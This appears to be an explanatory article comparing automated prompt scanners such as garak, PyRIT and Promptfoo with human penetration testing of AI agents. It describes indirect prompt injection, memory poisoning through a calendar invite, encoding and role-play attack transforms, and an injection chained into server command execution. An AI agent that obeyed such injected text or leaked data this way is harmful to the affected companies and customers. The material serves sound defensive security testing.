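# Can automated scanners and evaluations replace human penetration testing of AI agents?

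## What a penetration test of an AI agent has to find

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by using tools such as email, a browser, a database or a shell (a program that runs typed commands). In a penetration test, testers try to break into a specific system with its owner's permission, then demonstrate the flaws they found, explain the harm those flaws allow and recommend fixes. Companies have long bought these tests for their networks and websites. They are now connecting agents to their mailboxes and databases, and vendors sell software that they say can test those agents automatically. Whether this software can replace human testers depends on what kinds of flaws a test has to find.

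### Instructions and data in one input

A chatbot takes in a message and returns a reply. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an agent as a system that also perceives its environment, keeps state over many turns, makes plans and acts on them, and changes its environment through tools or messages to other agents.

An agent runs in a loop. An ordinary program combines the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, a description of each tool and any tool results so far into one long text. The model reads the text and produces either an answer or a request to call a tool. If the model requests a tool, the program carries out the call, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. So when a user asks for a summary of the morning's mail, a stranger's email ends up in the same text as the developer's instructions.

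*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, by technical staff at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes agent hijacking as a new case of an old problem, the lack of a clear line between trusted instructions and untrusted data. In an earlier form of the problem, visitors to a website typed database commands into a form field and the site ran them. Web developers could fix this reliably because database queries have a strict grammar, which lets a program mark off the part that is only data. Agent developers also mark off untrusted text and train models to respect the marks, but whether a model does so each time is a matter of probability.

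A prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The injection is indirect when it arrives in something the agent reads, such as an email or a web page, so the attacker never talks to the agent. In a jailbreak, by contrast, the user is the adversary and tries to get the model to break its developer's rules.

### Where the flaws can sit

Injection is only an attacker's way into the agent, though it gets most of the attention. Chu sorts attacks by the component they target, arguing that a designer who knows only an attack's type ("injection", "poisoning") still does not know where to put the defence. The survey has seven layers, some of them for groups of agents, supply chains and governance, but five are enough for a single assistant inside one company.

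A penetration test first checks whether the model itself follows planted instructions or gives way to a user who argues with it. Models are probabilistic, as CAISI points out, so the same request can produce a different result on a second run. A tester therefore learns little from one failed attack, and should repeat a successful one before reporting it.

The tester also has to list every place where an outsider can put text into the data the agent reads. Email and web pages are obvious places, but calendar invitations and tool descriptions are less so. Chu describes malicious tool servers that hide instructions in their tool descriptions and look to the agent like legitimate providers.

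An agent's tools and permissions determine how much harm a successful injection can do. CAISI added three kinds of attacker goals to an existing set of tests: running a program from an untrusted address, sending out the user's files in bulk, and emailing phishing links to everyone the user was due to meet. Its staff frequently got the agent to carry out all three. An agent without a shell or permission to send email could not have done any of this, even if the injection had succeeded. Testers also have to examine permissions in combination because, as Chu argues, a series of individually permitted actions can cause harm.

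Memory is the easiest layer to skip. Many agents keep notes between sessions, and a document the agent reads in one session can leave a note that changes what it does for another user three weeks later, without either session looking unusual. Chu reports that one published attack, MINJA, planted false entries in memory just by sending the agent queries, with an injection success rate of 98.2%. Chu surveyed 116 papers, 13 of them on benchmarks and evaluation, and found no benchmark that tests for attacks carried from one session to another. Chu classified the papers without a second reviewer, and the search largely left out conference talks, vendor advisories and red-team reports, so this is a gap in published research. Working testers may well be checking memory without writing papers about it.

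The last layer is the code around the model and the agent's containment. That code turns the model's output into commands, holds the passwords and decides which files a script may touch, and it can have the same kinds of bugs as any other software. Containment, such as a sandbox, a restricted account or a blocked network connection, determines whether a hijacked script can damage only a temporary folder or also reach the company's servers.

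Chu offers a theorem that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. The theorem doesn't cover the many attacks that cross layers, but it reasonably supports the practical lesson that a model which resists every known prompt injection doesn't protect against a database tool that returns any record to anyone who asks.

### Scan, evaluation, red teaming, penetration test

People use these four terms loosely, and a good deal of the argument about replacement comes from sliding between them.

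The standard American definitions of vulnerability scanning and penetration testing predate AI agents. They come from *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as Special Publication 800-115. According to the guide, a vulnerability scanner compares a system with signatures of known flaws. It is fast, but it raises many false alarms, misses many flaws, and establishes only that a flaw may exist. A penetration tester exploits the flaw to confirm it. The work has four phases: planning, in which the parties agree on rules and goals; discovery; attack; and reporting, which runs alongside the others. The tester uses whatever the attack yields, such as a password or a foothold on a second machine, to begin discovery again. Most penetration tests, according to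 the guide, look for combinations of vulnerabilities that give more access than any single one would.

The card industry distinguishes scanning from penetration testing more sharply. Under the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS, 2024), a scan alone is not a penetration test, and neither is an exercise that only tries to exploit what a scan found. Companies that handle card data must do both scans and penetration tests. According to the council's *Penetration Testing Guidance* (2015), a scan takes seconds or minutes per machine and happens at least every quarter, while a penetration test takes days or weeks and happens at least once a year. Young, in *Vulnerability Management for PCI DSS*, a slide deck from the council, adds that penetration testing "complements but does not replace scans".

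These definitions do not fit agents exactly. A network scanner often infers a flaw from a version number, whereas a prompt scanner sends a library of attacks to an agent and reports which succeeded, so it shows more than that a flaw "may exist". But it usually does not do the rest of the tester's work, which is to follow a successful attack to see where it leads, find its cause, and work out how much it would harm the company.

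An evaluation runs a fixed set of tasks and attacks and returns a rate, so that people can compare models or track one over time. CAISI uses hijacking scenarios, in which an agent gets a legitimate task, encounters an attack in the data, and counts as hijacked if it completes the attacker's task. The tools in such a test are typically simulated, so the rate gives some information about the model but doesn't cover tools that a company's own developers wrote, such as a database connector.

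Red teaming, the broadest of the four terms, means acting as the adversary, either manually or with automated tools. A penetration test targets one deployed agent, with its actual permissions and code. Staff at CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute were red teaming when they devised new attacks against one model in a simulated workspace, but this was not a penetration test because they did not attack a live system.

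Whether software can replace a penetration test depends partly on how the test is defined. The PCI Security Standards Council calls penetration testing "a highly manual process" and sets as its objective an attack by "a competent manual attacker". If penetration testing is manual by definition, software can never replace it. Scarfone and colleagues use the term more loosely, listing penetration testing among techniques that a team may perform by hand or with automatic tools, depending on the technique and the team's skill. Their reading is more useful because it leaves the question open to evidence.

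### An example agent with five flaws

This example uses an invented agent with invented flaws, an assistant at a mid-sized company. It reads employees' mail and calendars, sends mail on their behalf, queries the customer database and runs small scripts, for instance to produce a sales report. It keeps notes between sessions. Clerks who use it may see names and order histories, and managers may also see contracts and payment details.

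1. The known template. The assistant obeys a widely published injection. Anyone can copy the wording from the internet into an email, and when an employee asks for a summary of the inbox, the assistant does what the email tells it to.
2. The disguised step. The assistant also obeys an injection that nobody has published, which looks like a required part of the user's own task. An employee asks it to arrange a visit to a supplier; the supplier's email presents the sending of certain internal details as part of the booking procedure; the assistant sends them.
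3. The unchecked command. The script tool takes a piece of the model's output, such as a file name, and pastes it into a system command without checking it. Output of the right form makes the server run a second command of the attacker's choosing.
4. The ignored access level. The database tool logs in with one powerful account and never looks at who is asking. A clerk who politely requests a customer's payment details gets them.
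5. The poisoned calendar entry. An outsider sends an invitation with instructions in its description. The assistant reads it and saves a note to memory, and nothing else happens that day. In a later session, when someone asks about a customer, the note leads the assistant to put customer data into an outgoing email.

The known template and the disguised step are both failures of the model's behaviour, but a tool that works from a list of old attacks can find only the template. The unchecked command is a case of insufficient input validation, which Scarfone and colleagues listed as a common flaw in 2008. A tester may spot it within minutes by reading the code, but may never suspect it from chatting with the assistant alone. The ignored access level involves no attack text. To find it, the tester has to log in as a clerk and know what a clerk should not see, so a test that simulates only outsiders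 will miss it. A test that starts every attempt with a fresh session cannot find the calendar entry, however many attempts it makes.

The flaws are also worse together. On its own, the unchecked command looks like an internal problem, because only employees can ask for scripts. But the disguised step may let an outsider with only an email address use that flaw to run commands on the company's server. A tester who demonstrates this chain shows the company a risk it could miss if the two flaws were listed separately.

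The number of successful attacks also doesn't measure the number of flaws. If a tool sends two hundred variants of the known template and sixty work, the company has sixty successes but one finding, which is a distinct, reproducible flaw with a known cause and impact. Somebody has to group the successes by flaw. Different flaws also need different repairs. A developer can fix the unchecked command and the ignored access level with a modest change to the code. For the injections, the realistic advice is to limit the damage, for example by asking the user before any mail leaves the company.

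### What "replace" could mean

Replacing a human test could mean finding the same flaws. That is easy to score for the example agent, out of five, but harder for a real one, partly because human testers disagree with each other. According to *The Beginning of the End of Human Penetration Testing*, an opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine, two testers who attack the same application at the same time will often report completely different findings. A mismatch with one tester's list therefore does not by itself show that a tool is inadequate.

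Replacing human testing could also mean providing the same assurance, so that a company, its customers or its auditors can draw the same conclusions from the result. This is harder, and human tests provide less assurance than buyers tend to think. The PCI Security Standards Council holds that a penetration test has no pass or fail, and that finding nothing usually reflects badly on the tester rather than well on the system. Scarfone and colleagues note that testers work within a narrow scope and run out of time, while attackers take as long as they need. Still, a buyer can ask a human tester what they didn't get to. A clean report from a tool that never opened a second session gives no evidence about the agent's memory, and a reader may not notice the gap.

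It could also mean doing either of these at lower cost. That cost includes the time people spend checking what the software reports, as well as the software itself. Even ordinary vulnerability scanning needs a high degree of human involvement to interpret the results, according to the 2008 guide.

Vendors of automated testing argue mainly from time and cost. Help Net Security's *Training an AI agent to attack LLM applications like a real adversary* (2026) presents the argument of Novee, a start-up that sells an AI agent for testing other AI applications. A security team with 500 applications may test each one once a year or less, while model updates change how the applications behave even when the code stays the same. Skilled testers are scarce and expensive, and according to Novee, most of them never learned prompt injection or tool abuse. Much of this is plausible, though Novee profits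 if buyers believe it. PCI DSS already requires a new test after any significant change, and a new underlying model could reasonably count as one, so the complaint about infrequent testing is weaker than it sounds. The real obstacle is that few companies could afford to have people test that often.

A writer in Infosecurity Magazine compared AI testing tools with human testers and judged the tools much faster and at least as accurate. But the article discusses weaknesses in ordinary applications. AI's success at testing websites gives some reason to think it can also test agents, without showing that it can.

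The argument for keeping human testers is about context. Peapell (2026) writes in *Human-led, AI-assisted testing* that "AI finds vulnerabilities. Humans understand risk." Gunter Ollmann, chief technology officer of the testing company Cobalt, told IT Brew in *Almost all pen testers use AI* (2026) that the real threats are in "narrow scope gaps". Cobalt's survey found that 98% of penetration testers use AI at least a little and that 2% would let it chain a known exploit into a multi-step attack unsupervised. Testers have an obvious stake in the second answer, and Cobalt, which also trains its own AI systems, has a stake in both. In TechRadar's *The next evolution of the penetration test must include agentic AI*, the chief executive of Synack, another testing company, recommends AI for breadth and speed and people for creativity and business logic, a combination that Synack sells.

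Penetration tests done entirely by humans, which both camps argue over, are becoming rare. *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports research by CREST, an industry body for security testing firms, on providers of threat-led penetration tests, which imitate the methods of real attackers. Of these providers, 81% already use AI beyond the experimental stage, though with limited autonomy.

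## How prompt scanners generate attacks, and what they cover

A prompt scanner automates the most repetitive part of testing an agent, which is writing hundreds of hostile messages, sending them and recording the replies. Three free tools show the main ways to build one. NVIDIA's garak mostly sends attacks that people wrote in advance. Programmers use Microsoft's PyRIT toolkit to script attacks that can run over a whole conversation. Promptfoo uses a language model to write new attacks from a description of the application.

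### One scan from start to finish

To scan the example assistant with Promptfoo, a tester starts with a configuration file. According to Promptfoo's *Red team Configuration*, the file's most important parts are the target, plugins, strategies and purpose.

The target is whatever the scanner sends its messages to. Promptfoo's *Architecture* lists options that include a model on its own, a web address, a browser the scanner operates, and code the tester writes for the test. The scanner runs on the tester's computer and, according to Promptfoo's *Getting started*, can attack any address that computer can reach. For the assistant, the easy choice is the address the chat window sends messages to.

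A plugin generates attacks aimed at one kind of flaw. One plugin's attacks request other people's records, for example, and another's try to run shell commands through the model. An attacker model reads the application's purpose, a plain description of what it does and for whom, and writes five attacks per plugin unless the tester asks for more.

Strategies change how an attack reaches the target. The simpler ones are transforms, which rewrite a finished attack. An encoding transform puts the request into another notation, such as Base64, which represents data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. A capable model can still decode the request, but a filter that looks for forbidden words won't find any. Translating the request into another language may work if the developer tested refusals mostly in English. Role play wraps the request in a story or gives the user an invented position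 of authority. In an old example in NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, many more encoded attacks worked on ChatGPT than on an earlier model, which was vulnerable to only two encodings, probably because it couldn't read the rest.

Transforms, which Promptfoo calls strategies, multiply the number of tests in a scan. A copy of Promptfoo's example configuration on DagsHub calculates the total as tests per plugin × number of plugins × (1 + number of strategies). At the default of five tests per plugin, ten plugins with three strategies produce 200 tests. These still cover only ten kinds of flaw, because a request for somebody's salary tests for the same flaw when it is translated into another language.

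The "one" in the formula stands for the attacks in their plain form, which a tester should keep for comparison. SpecterOps' *Jailbreaker* (2026), which describes the security company's testing tool, explains that an encoded attack has not uncovered a new failure if the plain request already produces the bad behaviour.

Promptfoo then sends each attack, records the reply and passes it to another model, the grader, which decides whether the assistant did something it shouldn't have. Graders sometimes flag acceptable replies and sometimes miss real failures. Some strategies revise the attack after a refusal and try again until one works or the scanner reaches its limit. The scan report lists each vulnerability with its type, severity, route of attack and steps to fix it.

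The sequence in garak is much the same, but the parts have different names. A probe supplies the prompts and a detector checks the replies. By default, the tool requests ten replies to each prompt, which is sensible because a probabilistic model can respond differently each time. It then reports how many replies were acceptable. It logs every attempt in one file and the successful attacks in another, called the hit log.

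### Three designs and their current state

*The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026), from the security tool directory Agent Security Index, uses the projects' release dates as listed on GitHub on 9 November 2026.

| Tool | Owner | Where the attacks come from | Latest release |
|---|---|---|---|
| garak | NVIDIA | Mostly a fixed library | 0.17.1, 16 October 2026 |
| PyRIT | Microsoft | Prompts and scripts that the tester supplies | 1.1.0, 4 September 2026 |
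| Promptfoo | OpenAI | A model that reads a description of the application | 0.125.1, 25 October 2026 |

garak's library holds well-known jailbreaks, encoded injections, text with invisible characters and prompts that try to extract training data, among much else. It also has what it calls buffs, which paraphrase, encode or translate the stock prompts. A fixed library makes scans comparable: a company can send the same prompts before and after a model update and see what changed. But the prompts are public, so a model's developer can train against them, and a good score may reflect that training more than any general resistance.

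"Fixed" is no longer quite accurate, though. Garak's reference documentation describes a probe called Agent Breaker, off by default, which reads the agent's purpose and a list of its tools from a file. If the list is missing, the probe asks the agent what tools it has. A second model then looks for weaknesses in each tool and makes up to five attempts on it by default, improving the attack after each failure. *Promptfoo vs Garak* describes garak as limited to single-turn attacks, but this probe has made that description out of date. The comparison also isn't neutral, because its author, Webster, is Promptfoo's co-founder and chief executive.

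PyRIT leaves more to the tester. In a typical script, a component called an orchestrator takes a set of prompts and controls what is sent and when, a scorer rates each reply, and the tool logs the exchange. The orchestrator can open with a harmless question and work towards the real goal over several turns, basing each message on the last reply. Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) found these components strong but noted that PyRIT had no official library of attack patterns, so users had to assemble their own. They also had to find a model that would write attacks, because many established models refuse.

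That evaluation appeared in June 2026, so some of it may be out of date. PyRIT reached version 1.0 in July, and according to *PyRIT Assess*, a page by the consultancy Rubinlake, that version dropped the older programming interfaces, so existing scripts need rewriting. The project's package page, *Python Risk Identification Tool for generative AI (PyRIT)*, lists 1.1.0 as the current release. Microsoft wrote when it launched PyRIT in 2024 that automation is needed for scale but "is not a replacement for manual probing", and that its red team used automation for routine tasks and to find areas that needed a closer look.

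Promptfoo generates attacks based on the description the tester provides. For a chatbot in a personnel department, Webster's examples include a request for the salaries of all engineers and a user who claims to be the chief executive. No published library would contain versions of these that fit the company. Because the attacks are generated, two scans may send different ones unless the tester saves the first set and runs it again.

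OpenAI (2026) announced in March that it was acquiring Promptfoo, would keep developing the open-source project, and would build the technology into Frontier, its platform for company agents. The purchase was still subject to closing conditions, but by November Agent Security Index described Promptfoo as part of OpenAI. OpenAI's *Red teaming*, a page for developers, recommends Promptfoo and also offers large customers a managed service. A company whose agent runs on an OpenAI model may therefore be testing it with a scanner from the same firm. Anyone can inspect the scanner's code, which helps, but the architecture page describes a process in which the attacks come from a cloud service.

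### An access-control scan by NVISO

NVISO's *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming* (February 2026) shows such a scan in practice. Tanguy Snoeck, a consultant at the security firm, built a small chatbot with tools for checking the weather, fetching documents from the company's SharePoint store, and sending email. All three tools returned made-up data.

The chatbot had two users. The administrator could use every tool, and the test user was only supposed to get the weather. Before each message, the application inserted a short note with the user's role and permissions. Snoeck deliberately made this note the only safeguard, so if the model called a forbidden tool anyway, no code blocked the call.

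He then ran Promptfoo with three plugins, all concerned with access control:

- `bfla` (broken function level authorisation) checks whether users can perform actions that their account doesn't allow.
- `bola` (broken object level authorisation) checks whether they can reach particular records or files that they shouldn't see.
- `rbac` (role-based access control) checks whether the application keeps to the permissions of each role.

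The scan reported that the chatbot had behaved properly in 93.33% of tests. Snoeck read the replies and found a break that the grader had missed, which lowered the figure to 86.66%. NVISO doesn't give the number of tests, but the percentages fit 15, the number three plugins produce at the default of five tests each. If so, the grader caught one break and missed another.

In one test that the chatbot passed, it refused to give a confidential list of acquisition targets to a user who claimed to be travelling. In one that it failed, a user claimed to be joining the purchasing department and to have instructions to collect price lists, and the chatbot gave them the contents of the document. The second user's message contained no strange encoding or command to ignore previous instructions. It could have come from a real new employee, and a scanner that only reuses famous jailbreaks would be unlikely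 to send it.

Snoeck repeated the scan with a strategy that keeps rewriting an attack until it works. After he corrected the grading, 73.3% of tests passed. The break rate had doubled, from two in 15 to four in 15 (or eight in 30, if the second run also included the plain attacks). That is a rise of about 13 percentage points, though NVISO calls it a 10% increase in breaks. With so few tests, the difference could easily be luck, and Snoeck warns that a strategy won't always help.

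NVISO's exercise doesn't show that this access-control flaw was hard to catch by hand, although NVISO concludes that automation is essential for finding flaws that are. At a break rate of about 13%, somebody logged in as the test user and typing similar requests would expect to succeed after seven or eight attempts, and somebody reading the code would have noticed the missing permission check sooner. Snoeck also knew where the flaw was when he picked the plugins. All the breaks the scan reported came from the missing check and would be fixed by adding it, so a person would have had to merge them into a single finding.

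Still, the scanner found a real type of flaw with very little labour and without any published attack to copy. It did more than replay known attacks, which is all that scanners are usually thought to do.

### What the scanner can reach

Every attack on NVISO's chatbot came through the chat box, which suited a flaw that any user could trigger by asking. An outsider attacking the example assistant can't use its chat box and can only send it email. To imitate that attacker, a tester has to get hostile text into the mailbox, ask the assistant for a summary as an employee would, and watch what it does next.

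Promptfoo has a plugin for indirect injection, which its documentation describes as testing for instructions injected into variables in the prompt. The tester marks where an email's text would go, and the scanner fills it in. This is a fair test of how the model responds to a hostile email, but it leaves out the mail filter and the code that turns an email into text for the model, either of which might block the attack or make it worse. A tester can include them by writing a custom target that sends a real email and then asks the agent to summarize it. The scanner can then run hundreds of variants through the mailbox, but a person first has to recognize that the mailbox matters and write the code.

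Coverage also depends on what the scanner can observe after an attack. The Cloud Security Alliance found that PyRIT judged an agent's text replies but couldn't observe which tools the agent had called. An agent might refuse in its reply after it had already sent an email, or claim to have sent one when it hadn't. The alliance rated PyRIT's support for prompt-level testing at 80% and for checking the whole system's behaviour at 40%. It doesn't explain how it arrived at these numbers, so they are best read as informed opinion.

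Attacks that unfold over time are even harder to test. In the alliance's sample test for memory poisoning, the script tells the agent that an administrator gave it some instruction earlier, then checks whether the agent goes along with this. That tests whether the agent accepts a user's false claim about the past, not whether an outsider can write to its memory. Scanner makers have started on this problem. Promptfoo lists plugins for memory poisoning and for leaks between users' sessions, and another that checks whether a coding agent has left behind a scheduled job that will leak data later. But a scan through the chat box still can't deliver a calendar invitation from a stranger and then ask about a customer in a new session. The tester would have to connect the scanner to both the calendar and the chat box, and specify the order of the steps.

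A general attack library also contains nothing about a company's own rules. When a clerk asks the agent for a customer's payment details and gets them, the reply is polite and accurate, and it is a breach only because company policy forbids it. In *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026) make a similar point that a banking chatbot's success-rate score can mislead if the attacks have nothing to do with banking.

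Makers of application-aware scanners reply that the tester can supply the rules. Promptfoo's *Best Practices for Configuring AI Red Teaming* advises testers to describe the application's users, the data and tools those users can access, and anything the application is forbidden to do. Testers can also enter a specific policy, such as a ban on refunds outside the normal terms, and the attacker model will try to get the application to break it. Another setting lets them describe different states of the application, each with its own tests and grading. Red Hat has written about asago, an open-source framework that turns governance policies into tests, and Giskard's *Release Notes* announce an audit, new in November 2026, that explores an agent and builds a model of its risks before attacking it.

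Scanners and human testers both need somebody to explain a company's rules. Promptfoo advises writing down everything a human tester would need to start work, and warns that a scan without proper configuration "will miss vulnerabilities and produce unreliable results". If the briefing says only that "clerks have limited access", a competent human tester will ask what the limits are, but a scanner will usually run anyway. Automatic exploration helps only partly, because an agent can list its tools but not a rule that nobody wrote down.

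Strands Agents' *Red teaming*, the documentation of another testing tool, warns its own users that a pass "is evidence, not a guarantee".

### The example assistant under two scans

If the company first runs garak's standard probes against the chat window, they should find the known template, since its wording is public and the assistant obeys it. This test differs from the real attack because the instruction comes from the user instead of a stranger's email. Garak also has "latent injection" probes, which come closer to the real attack by hiding instructions inside a document. Release notes reproduced by Safety CLI mention one built around whois records, the public registration details of websites. With either kind of probe, the company would learn that its assistant is vulnerable to a well-known trick.

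The other four flaws would probably survive this scan. No public library contains the disguised step, because it depends on how this company books visits to suppliers. The standard probes are unlikely to include a request for a file name that doubles as a system command, or for a customer's payment details. Nothing in the scan sends a calendar invitation. Switching on Agent Breaker would make the scan more likely to find the unchecked command, since that probe analyzes each tool and might well test the script tool's inputs.

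If the company runs Promptfoo logged in as a clerk, with a careful description of both roles and all the tools, the scan should find that the database tool ignores the user's access level. The flaw closely resembles the one in NVISO's chatbot and is easier to trigger, because here the tool gives the data to anyone who asks. But the description has to say that clerks may not see payment details. Otherwise the grader may accept an answer that reveals them.

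The scan should also find the known template if the tester marks the email text as a place for injections. It is less certain to find the unchecked command. Promptfoo has a plugin for shell injection, but the grader can't detect a second command that runs on the server and leaves no trace in the reply. A tester who watches the server during the scan could catch it, but scanning the code directly is likely to be quicker.

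A scanner that makes five attempts per plugin is unlikely to produce the disguised step. An attacker model that knew the booking procedure could invent a convincing extra requirement, but somebody would first have to think of attacking through the procedure. More elaborate strategies would raise the chances. Promptfoo claims in its guidance that attacks over several turns "routinely add 70–90% more successful attacks", but it gives no data, and an outsider who sends one email doesn't get several turns with the assistant.

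A scanner would most likely miss the poisoned calendar entry too. The memory plugin might get the assistant to save a false note through the chat window. That would be a useful warning, but it wouldn't show that a stranger can do the same by sending an invitation, which is what makes the flaw urgent.

So the fixed probes would find one of the five flaws. The application-aware scan would probably find two, and might find a third with luck or help. With custom code for the mailbox and calendar, that scan could find more. Neither would be likely to report the chain that leads from the disguised step to the unchecked command. Promptfoo's architecture page describes a process in which testing ends once the scanner detects a vulnerability, and Agent Breaker also stops as soon as an attack works. A penetration tester would use that first success to look for the next one.

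## How a tool decides that an attack succeeded

A scanner that sends a thousand attacks gets a thousand replies back, and few companies would pay someone to read them all. The job falls to a judge, such as one of garak's detectors or Promptfoo's grader, which labels each attempt a success or a failure. The usual headline figure in a scan report is the attack success rate, which is the average of those labels when a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. Apart from the choice of letters, this is how Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, write it:

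ASR = (1/N) × Σ J(xᵢ, M(xᵢ))

In the formula, N is the number of attempts, xᵢ is one attack, M(xᵢ) is the target's reply to it, and J is the judge's label. The rate depends on the judge as well as the target, so a company that switches judges can get a different rate from the same replies.

### Keyword rules and model judges

A keyword rule searches the reply for particular words or patterns, such as the phrases models use to refuse. Erez and colleagues classify 82% of garak's built-in judges as keyword rules. These rules cost almost nothing to run and always give the same result for the same reply. They work well when success has a fixed form, for example when the tester has planted a password and can search the reply for it.

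Rules that search for particular text do badly when the meaning depends on context. *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) describes a rule that treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal, when the model had just announced that it was willing to write unethical content. Another rule looked for a character's name followed by a colon, and missed a successful attack because the model left out the colon.

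A model judge reads the attack, the reply and written criteria for success. It can recognise a refusal in words that nobody anticipated, but it can also misapply the criteria. In one of Brokman and colleagues' cases, the target gave two answers, one that refused and one that complied, and the judge marked the attack as failed because the reply contained a refusal. In another, a model writing the criteria invented a requirement that replies offer users a way to report problems, so when the target properly refused to help hack a school's computers, the judge marked the refusal as unsafe.

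Researchers at Fujitsu ran four scanners against four models with about 5,000 prompts and labelled over 1,000 of the replies by hand. They then calculated a margin of error for each scanner's reported success rates.

| Scanner | Main type of judge | Largest margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| garak | Keyword rules | 26.4% |
| PyRIT | Language model | 22.7% |
| CyberSecEval (Meta's tests for models that write code) | Pattern rules | 19.8% |
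| Giskard | Language model | 15.6% |

Garak's largest margin of error corresponded to a 37% error rate in detecting successful attacks. In that case, garak reported an attack success rate of 23%, so the margin of error was larger than the reported rate.

Brokman and colleagues rank PyRIT's judges as the most reliable overall, but their figures make that ranking doubtful. Some of the smallest margins look like misprints. One is 0.05% for a category with 41 prompts, where a single wrong label would be more than 2%. The study also tested 2024 versions of the scanners, all of which have changed since. Its general finding that every scanner's judge made a lot of mistakes has lasted.

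### The same replies under different judges

Two members of that team, Omer Hofman and Roman Vainshtein, later worked on *When Scanners Lie*, which isolates the judge's effect. The researchers ran garak 0.13.2 with 25 categories of attack against Mistral Small, Command A and GPT-5 mini. They repeated each scan three times and collected about 23,000 pairs of prompts and replies. Two judges then labelled the pairs. One was garak's default for the category, usually a rule, and the other was Grok 4.1 with a general description of what counts as success.

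The researchers treated a category as unstable if the two judges disagreed on more than 5% of the replies. Of the 25 categories, 22 were unstable, and in six of them the judges disagreed on more than half of the replies. Disagreement ranged from about 1% in the "continuation" category to 97% in the "misleading" category.

Disagreement between judges doesn't show which one is right, so the researchers added a third model, GPT-5.2, as a verifier. It worked through each case in steps without seeing the other judges' labels. In the unstable categories, garak's default judges matched the verifier 72% of the time, compared with 89% for Grok 4.1. In the "misleading" category, the default judge matched it only 2% of the time.

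The default rules beat Grok 4.1 as a judge in four categories. They led by nine points in "leak replay", which tests whether a model repeats text from its training data. Comparing strings is a natural way to check that. A majority vote among three model judges scored 88%, slightly below Grok 4.1 alone. The best result, just under 90%, came from using model judges in 17 categories and the default rules in the rest.

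Even with the better judge, the reported rates could be off by up to 33 percentage points in either direction. The researchers got this figure from the share of replies on which Grok 4.1 and the verifier disagreed. It is a worst case, because a rate would be that far off only if all the disputed labels were wrong in the same direction.

"Accuracy" in this experiment means agreement with GPT-5.2. To check GPT-5.2, the paper's first author labelled 200 replies and agreed with it on 93%. GPT-5.2 had counted ten failed attacks as successes and missed four successful ones. That is good enough to show that some of garak's rules are badly wrong, but with only about eight replies per category, the check gives little indication of how far to trust the 89% in any one category.

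Two models can also agree because they make the same mistake. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared the verdicts of four specialised model judges with human labels for 6,642 replies that four open-weight models gave under attack. Overall, the judges did only slightly better than chance, and on some types of request they were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong.

That result makes the judges look worse than they are overall, because people labelled only replies that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful. This excluded most of the plain refusals, which any judge should get right. But a tester who has just run a scan has much the same task of sorting flagged replies, and these judges would have been little help.

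### False alarms when successes are rare

Suppose a scanner attacks the example assistant 1,000 times and 20 of the attacks truly succeed. The judge catches 90% of the successes and wrongly flags 10% of the failures.

| | Judge says success | Judge says failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeded | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Attack failed | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 116 | 884 | 1,000 |

The scan reports a success rate of 11.6%, although the true rate is 2%. The judge labelled 900 of the 1,000 attacks correctly, but a judge that labelled every attack a failure would have been correct 980 times. If the assistant had resisted every attack, the scan would still have reported a success rate of 10%.

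A person must now read 116 replies to find the 18 real successes. This is the first part of triage, and the work it takes depends heavily on how many false alarms the judge produces. If 17 of the 18 successes are variants of the known template and one is the disguised step, the scan has produced two distinct findings.

The two successes that the judge missed are a more serious problem. They are among 884 replies that nobody will read, and if no other reply revealed the same flaw, the company won't learn about it. A tester can usually adjust how readily a judge counts a reply as a success. For a penetration test it makes sense to accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer successes, since a person can throw the false alarms out.

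Retrying an attack makes a false alarm more likely. If a judge wrongly flags 10% of failed attempts, and its mistakes are independent of each other, the chance of at least one false alarm is 41% after five failed attempts and 65% after ten. A tool that stops at the first reported success, as garak's Agent Breaker does, may stop at a false alarm and miss a real flaw. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged replies for each goal before concluding that an attack works. Attack programs that use the judge's verdicts to choose their next attempt can also end up exploiting the judge's mistakes instead of flaws in the agent.

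### Comparing one release with the next

Some users of scanners say that they don't need the true rate, only to know whether a new release is better than the old one. This would be reasonable if the judge's errors stayed the same, but the comparison can still be hard to read. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the expected rate as:

reported rate = (share of successes caught × true rate) + (share of failures flagged × (1 − true rate))

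If the company cuts the true rate in the example from 2% to 1%, the reported rate only falls from 11.6% to 10.8%. With 1,000 attempts, chance could easily produce a change of that size. Now suppose that the new release is no more secure but gives clearer refusals, so the judge wrongly counts 5% of failed attacks as successes instead of 10%. The reported rate drops to 6.7%, and the company wrongly concludes that the release is more secure.

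Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft show that this can happen even when a judge is equally accurate on two systems. In their example, attacks succeed half the time against each system, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. It reports success rates of 46% for one and 60% for the other because it makes different kinds of mistakes on each. They also cite earlier research in which two judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for a successful attack, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

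Success rates are also comparable only if each attack gets the same number of tries. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues found a study that reported 89% success for its own method and 31% for a rival, but it had allowed its own method 392 replies per request and the rival only one. A company that turns on retries between two releases will make the same mistake if it compares their success rates.

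It is possible to correct for the judge's errors. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a standard formula, which rearranges the one above:

true rate = (reported rate − share of failures flagged) / (share of successes caught − share of failures flagged)

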